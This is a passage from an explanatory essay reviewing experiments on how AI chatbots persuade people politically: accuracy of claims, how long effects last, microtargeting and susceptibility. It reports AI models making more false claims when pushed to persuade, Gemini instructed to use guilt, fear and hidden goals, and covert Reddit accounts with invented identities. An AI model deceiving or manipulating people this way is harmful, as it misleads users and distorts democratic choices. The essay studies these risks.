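The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims weren't associated with extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Models pushed to produce more facts may make more false claims because they run out of accurate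 ones.

Errors can also favour one side. In the election experiments, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to a press release on Nature Asia (2025). If a supplier's model was trained on less information about one party's record, or on more falsehoods in its favour, it may distort the contest without anyone intending it.

Listeners were poor at detecting false claims. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones, and the two were about equally associated with changes in opinion. Lippmann had the same worry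 about false premises that no debater challenges. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, but an ordinary user would have had trouble telling them apart.

### How long the change lasts

Most of the change wears off. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. About a third of the shift in the election experiments remained several weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*.

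The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies they had discussed a median of ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

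One short text conversation still had some effect after ten months, which is striking. People who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would probably not have kept it up for that long. But the effect shrank over time, so a campaign that needed the full 13 points would have to reach voters shortly before they voted, and an elite that depended on persuasion to stay in power would have to keep persuading. Repeated conversations might have a larger and more lasting effect, or people might tire of them. These experiments don't show which, because they measured the lasting effect of only one conversation.

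### From opinion to action

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The study recruited 14,779 British adults, and signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

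Yet the models and instructions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, and across eight persuasion strategies it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7. This may be because, in an exploratory analysis, the change in opinion came mainly from people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

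These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few conditions. For the 15 combinations, a rough calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.5 to just over 0.5, so there could still be a moderate relationship. All eight strategies also worked fairly well at getting signatures, which left little variation for opinion change to predict. The safer conclusion is that nobody knows how many votes a given shift in opinion would produce.

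AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In the last of the four experiments against human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is also much easier than abandoning a party one has supported for years.

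### Deliberate manipulation

In these experiments, researchers mostly asked models to argue well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead asked their company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, to manipulate people. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India and covered public policy, finance and health.

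Some participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest talked with the model, which always had a hidden goal. One version of the model was also instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The other was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and turning people against an out-group. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not.

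On policy questions, both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the manipulative instructions made no detectable difference. They had some effect in other areas, making people more likely to strengthen an existing view in finance and to switch sides in health. People changed their views less in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned other people, but these are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested.

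Both versions of the model in the study hid their goal, and one also used pressure tactics. The study therefore doesn't show that honesty works as well as manipulation. A model that stated its goal at the start would have been a better test of honesty.

The results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On public policy, Indians were less likely to strengthen an existing belief but more likely to agree to sign a petition or donate. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen a belief on policy and to donate. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so the results don't show whether Indians respond differently to manipulation in particular or to persuasion of any sort. Still, most of the other large experiments took place in Britain or North America, and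 their results may be a poor guide to what would happen in India, the world's largest democracy.

### Whether a flood of facts is manipulation

Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* contrasts psychological manipulation with the use of many factual claims, and attributes the models' power mainly to the claims. But the two can overlap, because a chatbot can use false claims to manipulate people without flattery or fear. Suppose the chatbot that favours free buses now makes 22 claims in nine minutes, seven of them false, and the resident decides to vote yes.

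One can reasonably argue that this isn't manipulation. Most of the claims are true, and the resident has considered them and may leave knowing more about buses. The effect also seems to persist when people know that the speaker is an AI and that it is trying to persuade them. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia reports, and their views still shifted. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues also found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive.

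But the participants didn't know which claims were false, and they had a new claim to judge about every half-minute. Whether that exploits a weakness in their judgement depends on why people find a larger number of claims more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight to the argument, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. In either case people would be responding to reasons, even if some were bad. Or they might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it, and a persuader who relied on that would be exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

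It is also hard to tell whether anyone intends to deceive. The model may produce false claims as a by-product of supplying more facts, without being instructed to deceive anyone. But a supplier or campaign is manipulating people if it has seen accuracy fall from 78% to 62% under a particular instruction and still uses that instruction because it persuades more people. It is knowingly giving them false claims to change their minds, even if it didn't choose the individual claims.

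If every claim were true, the chatbot would again be in the barrister's position. If it mixed true and false claims, an experiment could test how much of the change in opinion came from the false ones. Researchers could tell people afterwards which claims were false and ask them to rate the policy again. If opinion returned most of the way to where it started, the false claims contributed more to the change than existing results suggest.

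## What personal data adds to AI persuasion

Most of the chatbots in these experiments knew almost nothing about the people they were persuading, but the public often fears a persuader that knows a great deal. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, trace much of the media attention on microtargeting to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. If such data made messages much more persuasive, whoever held the most of it would have an advantage that rivals couldn't easily copy.

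People use "microtargeting" for three practices. A campaign can use data to choose whom to contact, to choose which of several messages each group gets, or to write a new message for one person.

### Choosing whom to contact

A campaign needs only a rough guess about who might change their mind or stay at home to choose whom to contact. Suppose one resident in five is undecided about free buses, and a leaflet moves undecided people by 8 points and everyone else by 1. The same leaflet would move its readers by an average of 2.4 points if sent at random, and by 8 points if sent only to the undecided.

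*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) studied online advertisements recorded by a tool that about 13,500 Americans used in the six weeks before the 2016 election. It found 59,771 advertisements from undisclosed sponsors that seemed designed to keep the other side's supporters from voting for their candidate. Some called for a boycott of the election, and others promoted a third party. Non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states received a disproportionate number. One Russian advertisement, presented as the work of an African American group, was targeted using Facebook's list of interests, which included Martin Luther King Jr.

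Turnout was about 1.9 percentage points lower among people who saw these advertisements than among people who didn't see them but were similar on 35 characteristics. The advertisements weren't assigned at random, though, so the sponsors may have picked people who were already less likely to vote for reasons those characteristics didn't cover.

In a theoretical model by Eldar and Hidir, in *Political influence through microtargeting*, a politician often does best by targeting groups that favour the opponent rather than undecided voters. This would help explain negative campaigning.

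Cheap AI should make this sort of selection less valuable, because a campaign that can afford to talk to everyone has less need to choose. But selection would still help a campaign that wants to keep a message away from people who would object to it or correct it.

### Choosing which message to send

Deciding which message suits which group requires different data, on how people of each type have reacted to each message. Ben Tappin and colleagues collected such data in a 2022 experiment described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They showed more than 23,000 participants video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income and recorded which ones worked on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new participants the best single advertisement, one chosen at random, or the one a statistical model predicted would work best on someone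 like them.

Matching advertisements to one trait, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the single best advertisement. If the best one moved opinion by 3 points, a matched one would move it by about 5. Matching on several traits added nothing. One likely reason is that party already predicts much of how people react. Another is that four traits with two values each would divide the participants into 16 groups, leaving fewer people in each to learn from. The gain varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

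David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that political campaigns rarely get this kind of data. A company that advertises products on Facebook can learn who bought them, but a campaign seldom finds out how anyone voted. An AI supplier may be better placed, since it can see how each user responds to an argument.

### The right comparison

Personal data adds to persuasion only if a message tailored to one person works better than the best message written for everyone. Comparing the tailored message with no message at all would also count the effect a generic message would have had. To separate the two effects, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write three types of 200-word political messages. Some were based on up to nine of the reader's own traits, such as age, race and party, some on the wrong traits, and some on no personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each type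 of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

| Issue | Reader's own traits | Wrong traits | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

GPT-4's tailored messages seem to be 4.8 points more persuasive than no message and 1.7 points more persuasive than messages tailored to someone else. They were 1.4 points less persuasive than messages written without personal data. The last two average differences could be due to chance, but on China and NATO the untailored message was clearly more persuasive. Each additional trait given to GPT-4 was associated with a 0.13-point increase in persuasion, which is indistinguishable from zero.

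Hackenburg and Margetts also found no significant difference in how well tailored messages worked on people with different levels of education or political engagement. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that personal data is especially useful for manipulating the less informed. Tailored messages did work better on people aged 46 or over than on younger people.

### Experiments that found a gain

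The best-known positive results come from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In their first study, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for an "extraverted and enthusiastic" person and one for a "reserved and quiet" person. The 120 participants said which ad in each pair was more effective and then took a personality test. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extravert's ad, and there were similar patterns for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. The pattern held, more weakly, in a second sample of 471 people. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no detectable difference.

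But both advertisements in each pair were tailored. The study shows that a matching message beats one written for the opposite personality, which is like comparing the first two columns of the table. It doesn't show that either would have beaten a good advertisement written for everyone. Participants were also judging phone advertisements, and the one they thought was better may not be the one that would have changed their minds.

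Studies of political advertisements have found something similar. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed British Facebook advertisements to two groups, of 440 and 804 people. Participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its language suited their level of openness to experience. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that matched advertisements kept an advantage even when pop-up warnings told people about the matching. The matching may still be objectionable, since people can resent a technique and still respond to it.

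In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms, in a live ten-minute written debate with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and party. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

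That figure combines the advantage of GPT-4 over a human with the advantage of having personal data. GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 22%, an increase that could be due to chance. Adding the data raised them by a further 49%, and multiplying the two (1.22 × 1.49) gives the 81%. The original article described the data's contribution as statistically significant, but the researchers withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible range for the 49% that runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase.

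The corrected result is compatible with both no gain and a very large one. People given the same personal data about their human opponents were, if anything, less persuasive than people without it, though this could also be chance. Debaters were told which side to defend, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to move further towards that side. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have come from GPT-4 keeping people from convincing themselves of their assigned side.

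### Splitting the effect of a conversation

Much larger experiments have put tighter limits on the gain from personal data. Argyle and colleagues compared a generic message from GPT-4 with one that used the reader's age, religion, income, occupation, home city, party and other details. Across two experiments on immigration and schools, with about 3,700 participants, the two types of message were about equally persuasive. The researchers could have detected a difference of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, but they could have missed a smaller one. They also tested chatbot conversations, but these can't show what personal data adds, because the chatbot had the data in every persuasive conversation.

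The *Science* experiments were large enough to measure a smaller gain. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. One gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. Another trained the model on earlier conversations labelled with this information and nine personal details, such as age and party. The third used the same data to predict which of several draft replies would persuade that person most. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

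Suppose the chatbot in the bus study performed equally well. Residents who chatted about cooking would end with an average agreement of 50. Those who discussed buses would end at 58.5 if the chatbot didn't have their personal data, and at 58.93 if it did. The personal data would therefore account for 0.43 of the 8.93-point effect, or about 5%, and for 7% at the top of the plausible range. The instruction to supply facts and evidence, which requires no personal data, added more than five times as much as the personal data did.

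A study with a few hundred participants can't tell a gain of 0.43 points from zero. With the bus study's design, researchers would need about 37,000 people in each group to bring the margin of error down to that size. Recording people's opinions beforehand, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, reduces the number needed, but not to a few hundred. A small study that finds a clear gain from personal data has probably overestimated it.

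### Why the gain is usually small

Personal data can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose half the residents care mainly about the cost of free buses and half about clean air. An argument about the thing they care about moves them by 10 points, and the other argument moves them by 6. Sending everyone the cost argument moves opinion by 8 points on average. Perfect matching would move it by 10, so data could add at most 2 points. It would add 1 point if it identified the right argument three times out of four, and nothing if it were no more accurate than a coin toss.

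Personal data seems to add little to conversations, perhaps because a chatbot with nine minutes to talk can make both arguments to everybody. People also reveal what they care about as they talk, so a chatbot that starts with no data soon has some. The 0.43 points measure the value of having the data in advance, and adapting to what someone says could add more.

The type of data matters too. Teeny and Matz, who worked on the personality studies, argued that Hackenburg and Margetts should have expected to find no benefit from personalizing messages, because they gave GPT-4 simple demographic traits, which are less informative than a psychological profile. Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) answered that traits like party and age strongly shape political attitudes and are what campaigns have. It added that they had measured changes in attitude directly, unlike several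 of the studies cited against them. Both sides may be right, since psychological data could be more useful than demographic data but too hard for most campaigns to get.

Even accurate traits may be a poor guide to what will persuade someone. GPT-4 had to guess what a 50-year-old Republican would find convincing, and Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have written for a stereotype. Tappin's team knew how thousands of people had reacted to each advertisement, which probably explains much of why matching helped them when GPT-4's tailoring didn't. But the *Science* experiments also used data on reactions to choose replies and still found only a small gain, perhaps because there was less left to gain in a conversation.

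The topic also matters. People may have no firm opinion about an iPhone advertisement, so its style can sway them. In the debates with GPT-4, the personalised model's estimated advantage over a human was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, on topics where people tended to hold strong opinions.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised AI on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments after Reddit let the forum's moderators release them.

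For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best one, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had previously changed people's minds, and some were personalised. To personalise a reply, AI models inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

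The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part or to have a machine profile them, and some accounts used invented identities, such as that of a trauma counsellor. At least some of the AI agents had instructions to disregard ethical considerations. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the researchers' draft paper was withdrawn, and the lead investigator received a formal warning.

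The episode shows that a small team with commercially available models could profile strangers and argue with them for months before the public found out. It can't show how much the profiling added to the arguments' persuasiveness, because the released comments aren't labelled as generic or personalised, so nobody outside the original team can compare the two. Users publicly credited each account with changing between 6 and 12 opinions, but without a comparison we can't know how many of those another commenter would have changed. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 46% of the comments referred to someone's identity, but their examples include a remark about teenagers in general, so this figure doesn't measure personalisation.

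### Assistants that remember

All these results come from models that have since been replaced, and even the newest date from spring 2025. Newer models might make better use of the same data. A more important limit is how little personal data the models had. In the large political experiments, they had at most a person's questionnaire answers and, in some cases, a written explanation of the person's view. An assistant that someone has used every day for two years could have information on which newspapers they trust, what worries them about money, and which arguments have changed their mind before.

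Developers are already designing systems to use this kind of history. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent for persuading the same user over several years. The agent stores past conversations, an estimate of the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked, and how the user has negotiated. The design isn't specifically political, since the conversations can include details of the user's vehicle, and the paper doesn't establish that memory would change anyone's vote.

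A long history would give the persuader a record of how this particular person reacts, which most of these experiments lacked. That record would help the persuader choose the right argument more often, but in the bus example the gain couldn't exceed the 2 points that perfect knowledge added. A user's trust in an assistant might matter more. If a user has found it reliable on medical and tax questions for two years, they might stop checking what it tells them about a ballot measure, which would make all its arguments more persuasive. Campaigns and ministries can buy demographic data, but the supplier holds the conversations and controls the assistant that the user trusts.

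## Which people are easier to persuade or deceive

The second step of the argument is that people who know little about politics are easier to steer. Someone who has never heard the other side of a case has no counterarguments to it. But that person also skips the article and closes the chat window, and so never sees the message meant to persuade them.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller built both tendencies into one model in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Before a message can change someone's opinion, the person has to receive it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then has to accept it. Therefore

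probability of change = probability of receiving the message × probability of accepting it once received

Zaller measured attention to politics with factual questions, such as which party has a majority in Congress. In his model, attentive people are more likely to receive a political message but also more likely to reject it, because they notice when it conflicts with their values or comes from the other party. An inattentive conservative may accept a liberal argument because they don't recognize it as liberal.

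The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the two effects combine.

| Attention to politics | Receives the message | Accepts it once received | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The least attentive people are eight times as likely as the most attentive to accept what they hear, but they hear so little that they change their minds slightly less often. Moderately attentive people change their minds about three times as often as either group. Zaller found a similar pattern in elections to the House of Representatives, where moderately aware voters were the most likely to defect to the other party's incumbent.

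Inattentive people lose this protection if the message becomes hard to miss. If AI raised their chance of receiving it from 0.1 to 0.5, and they stayed as ready to accept it, their chance of changing their minds would rise from 0.08 to 0.40, the highest of the three groups. They would overtake the middle group once their chance of receiving the message passed 0.31. If the three groups were equal in size, the share of the public that changed its mind would rise from 14% to 25%.

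In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Markus Prior argued that many Americans with little interest in politics used to watch the evening news because their few channels showed nothing else at that hour, and that they stopped when cable gave them alternatives. AI could expose such people to politics again without their looking for it. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Jacob Teeny, one of the researchers who tested personality-matched iPhone advertisements, gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

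But rivals could also reach inattentive people. If two opposing messages each had a 0.5 chance of reaching them and a 0.8 chance of being accepted if it did, each would have a 0.40 chance of moving them, and the group's average opinion would hardly change. Inattentive people are therefore most at risk when only one side can reach them.

Paying attention to politics protects people much less when all the leaders they trust agree. In Zaller's best-known example, the Vietnam War, prominent politicians in both parties supported the war in 1964, and support was highest among the most attentive Americans, liberals as well as conservatives. By 1970 the leaders had divided over the war, and so had attentive liberals and conservatives. A united elite might therefore have its most faithful followers among people who read the news every day. Zaller called this domination only if leaders get citizens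 to hold opinions they wouldn't hold if they knew the best available information, which is as hard to observe as entrenchment.

### When everyone receives the message

Survey experiments can isolate acceptance, the second half of the model, because nearly all participants receive the message. If acceptance fell from 0.8 to 0.1 as attention rose, the opinions of the least attentive participants would shift about eight times as far as those of the most attentive.

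In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock brought together many survey experiments in which Americans received arguments or evidence about policy. People of different parties, ages and levels of education tended to move in the same direction and by similar amounts. Suppose car owners rate free buses at 30 out of 100, people without cars rate them at 60, and both groups read the same favourable report. Their ratings might rise to 35 and 65. The groups would still be 30 points apart, which could make it look as if the report had no effect, even though both had become more favourable.

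Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on campaign advertisements during the 2016 American presidential race. They similarly found that the effects were small regardless of who was watching.

Most samples are too small to detect modest differences between groups, so the evidence rules out an eightfold gap much more firmly than a gap of a third or a half.

A direct test also found little support for Zaller's explanation for resistance. If attentive people reject messages because they recognise them as the other side's, an argument should persuade partisans less when they learn that their own leader disagrees with it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) told partisans that their leader disagreed, and the argument persuaded them just as much as it persuaded people who hadn't heard the leader's position.

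Distrusting a source may help people resist persuasion more than disagreeing with what it says. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to correct participants' misconceptions in a three-round debate, and it was less persuasive when a warning had described it as politically biased. People who follow politics closely already know the leanings of many newspapers and broadcasters, so they don't need such a warning about them, but they may not know the leanings of a chatbot.

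If acceptance is about the same for everyone, Zaller's multiplication implies instead that the most attentive people are the most likely to change their opinions. With an acceptance rate of 0.3 in all three groups, the probabilities of change become 0.03, 0.15 and 0.27. In practice the most attentive people's opinions are fairly stable, probably because they have already heard most of the arguments and soon hear replies to new ones.

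In that case, knowledge of the particular subject is what protects people. A retired teacher who knows a lot about school funding may not know how regulators set electricity prices, and an unfamiliar fact about electricity could persuade her as easily as anyone else. The *Science* experiments covered 707 issues, and nobody is well informed about all of them, so "the less informed" includes almost everyone on some question.

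### Whether knowledge makes people more biased

Some researchers have argued that knowledgeable people are the worst at changing their minds. *Motivated reasoning* means judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge studied it in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) by having American students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students readily accepted arguments for their own side and looked for faults in the others. When they could choose what to read, they mostly chose sources that agreed with them. After reading both sides, many held more extreme opinions than before. These tendencies were clearest among students who had strong views or knew a lot about politics.

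Dan Kahan and colleagues found a similar pattern with numbers in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed some participants the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the other patients, but the cream looks effective because 223 is by far the largest number. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to notice that the cream's users did worse.

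Other participants saw the same kind of figures presented as changes in crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. For this group, skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed with each other more than the least numerate did.

Later work has mostly failed to confirm that skill makes the bias worse. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson et al., 2021) repeated the experiment and didn't find the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. In three large survey experiments, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no sign of the hardening of opinion that Taber and Lodge had reported. People who read evidence against their views tended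 to move towards that evidence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. An economist who has read fifty studies of the minimum wage should barely change her view after reading one more that contradicts them, though it should strongly influence a student who has read none. Her resistance may reflect the weight of the earlier studies rather than bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have argued that the standard experiments can't distinguish the two, because they don't separate people's political loyalties from their prior beliefs about the facts. To show bias, an experiment would have to find that the economist holds unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard than welcome evidence that is just as surprising to her.

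Knowledge therefore seems unlikely to make people reason worse, but knowledgeable people are still partisans, and they have more arguments for what they want to believe.

### The biases of politicians

Elites may make the same reasoning errors as less informed people, which would make those people harder to exploit. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision tasks to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as the citizens. They were more willing to keep funding a failing project because of the money they had already spent on it. They also stuck more firmly to a policy when the researchers presented it as the current one, and their willingness to take risks depended heavily on whether the wording stressed gains or losses.

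Politicians' existing opinions also affect how they interpret evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information that either suited or contradicted their views. Their prior attitudes distorted their answers, and giving them more evidence increased the distortion, which the researchers had not expected. If this holds more widely, an AI might be less persuasive when it gives a committed politician many facts than when it gives only a few.

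These studies don't show that central bankers or AI engineers share the same faults. An elite also doesn't have to be free of bias to manipulate others, since a politician who does badly on a decision task can still hire a good pollster. But a manipulator might do better to target politicians than voters. A company that wants to change a liability clause needs to persuade a few dozen legislators, many of whom know little about the subject. The large AI experiments recruited members of the public, so we don't know whether a chatbot would persuade legislators as easily as it persuades voters.

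### Who believes false headlines

Believing something false is different from being moved by an argument. Researchers usually test whether people believe false claims by asking them to judge real and invented headlines, and the results depend on how the answers are scored. Suppose two readers each see ten true headlines and ten false ones. The first labels eight of each correctly. The second is suspicious of everything and calls all twenty false. Scoring only the false headlines would rank the second reader higher, even though only the first can tell true headlines from false ones.

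Sultan and colleagues separated these two qualities in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024), a meta-analysis of 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans made 256,337 judgements. Participants correctly identified about 69% of true headlines and 67% of false ones.

Education made no clear difference to how well people told true headlines from false ones, which counts against the assumption that less educated people are more gullible. Older people did better than younger people, and they were also more inclined to call headlines false. The same was true of people who scored well on tests of analytic thinking, which use problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Democrats did better than Republicans, though this comparison depends a good deal on which headlines the researchers pick. Showing the source of each headline helped both groups, especially Republicans.

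People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics. The more analytic participants were better judges overall, but they showed this bias more strongly. Kahan's idea therefore still has some support, even though his own experiment hasn't replicated well.

The meta-analysis didn't examine political knowledge, so it is only indirect evidence about the premise. A single headline is also much easier to judge than a conversation with dozens of claims. If better informed listeners in the contest with expert humans had been good at spotting false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues would probably have found a clearer link between those claims and suspicions of lying.

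### Why older people still share more false news

Older people do well on these tests, but they spread more false news in practice. In *Less than you think* (2019), Guess, Nagler and Tucker combined survey answers with records of respondents' Facebook posts during the 2016 American election campaign. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites as the youngest group, although more than 90% of all users shared none.

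Part of the explanation may be that older people see more false news, so they can end up believing more false stories than younger people even if they are better at spotting them. For example, a 70-year-old who sees 40 false headlines in a month and spots 75% of them will miss ten, while a 25-year-old who sees ten and spots 60% will miss four.

The test also differs from Facebook in that participants have to judge whether a headline is true, which makes them think about accuracy. Someone scrolling through a feed may share a story because it is funny or embarrasses the other party, without considering whether it is true. Older Americans tend to be more interested in politics and more attached to a party, so they have more reason to share political stories of any kind. The samples may also differ, since a 70-year-old who takes online surveys is probably more at ease on the internet than most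 people that age.

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg et al., 2019) also found that exposure was very uneven, with 1% of the users studied accounting for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. The people most likely to engage with these sources were older, conservative and highly engaged with political news. This is nearly the opposite of what the five-step argument assumes, because the people who saw the most false news followed politics closely and most inattentive people never saw any.

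### Who moves most in conversations with AI

AI might change this by persuading everyone equally well, or by persuading the less informed especially well. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues divided listeners into 49 subgroups, splitting them 14 ways by demographic, political and psychological characteristics. AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the subgroups, by 3.3 to 9.0 points.

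Only two characteristics, initial agreement with the policy and knowledge of the issue, clearly affected the size of AI's lead. AI led by 8.7 points among people who had initially agreed relatively little with the policy and by 3.7 among those who had agreed more, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to increase their agreement. It led by 7.0 points among people with low knowledge of the issue and by 5.4 among those with high knowledge.

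These figures measure how much further AI moved people than human persuaders did, not how far people moved in total, so they don't show which group is easier to persuade. For example, AI's lead would be 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people if humans moved them by 5 points and AI by 12, and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable people if humans moved them by 9 and AI by 14.4. The more knowledgeable group would then be easier to persuade, even though AI's lead was smaller there. The figures do show that replacing human campaigners with AI would make a slightly bigger difference among people who know less about the issue.

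Estimates of total effects by level of knowledge or education are harder to find. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded both in the *Science* experiments, but their supplement has no section on how the effects varied with either. The supplement to Chen and colleagues' comparison of chatbots and advertisements has no such section either.

The *Science* experiments offer indirect evidence about differences by education. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their results to match the British population by age, sex and education, and reached substantively identical conclusions. A very large gap between education groups would probably have shown up. Suppose, for example, that 60% of participants were graduates, compared with 35% of the population. If a conversation moved graduates by 7 points and everyone else by 13, reweighting would raise the average effect from 9.4 points to 10.9. If the effects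 were 8.6 and 10.6 points, it would raise the average only from 9.4 to 9.9, which is easy to overlook. A modest gap could therefore still exist, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign of one in their much smaller test of tailored messages.

The tiny benefit of using personal data to choose messages also leaves open whether the less informed are easier to persuade. They could respond twice as strongly as other people to every message, and their data would still not help anyone choose which message to send them.

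People with an opposing view were quite easy to persuade. In the *Science* experiments, participants who initially disagreed with a statement moved by 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants. They had more room to move on the scale, so this doesn't prove that they were more open-minded, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mostly shut out arguments they dislike.

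Differences between political camps are also difficult to interpret. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view on the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants, so the two sides of the argument went to different people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 26.2 percentage points when it argued for these policies and 11.8 when it argued against them, and the other three models showed similar gaps. Democrats tend to favour both policies, so the gap may mean that conservatives are easier to persuade, but the researchers suggest that it could also come from the models, the participants that the recruitment site attracts, or the choice of issues.

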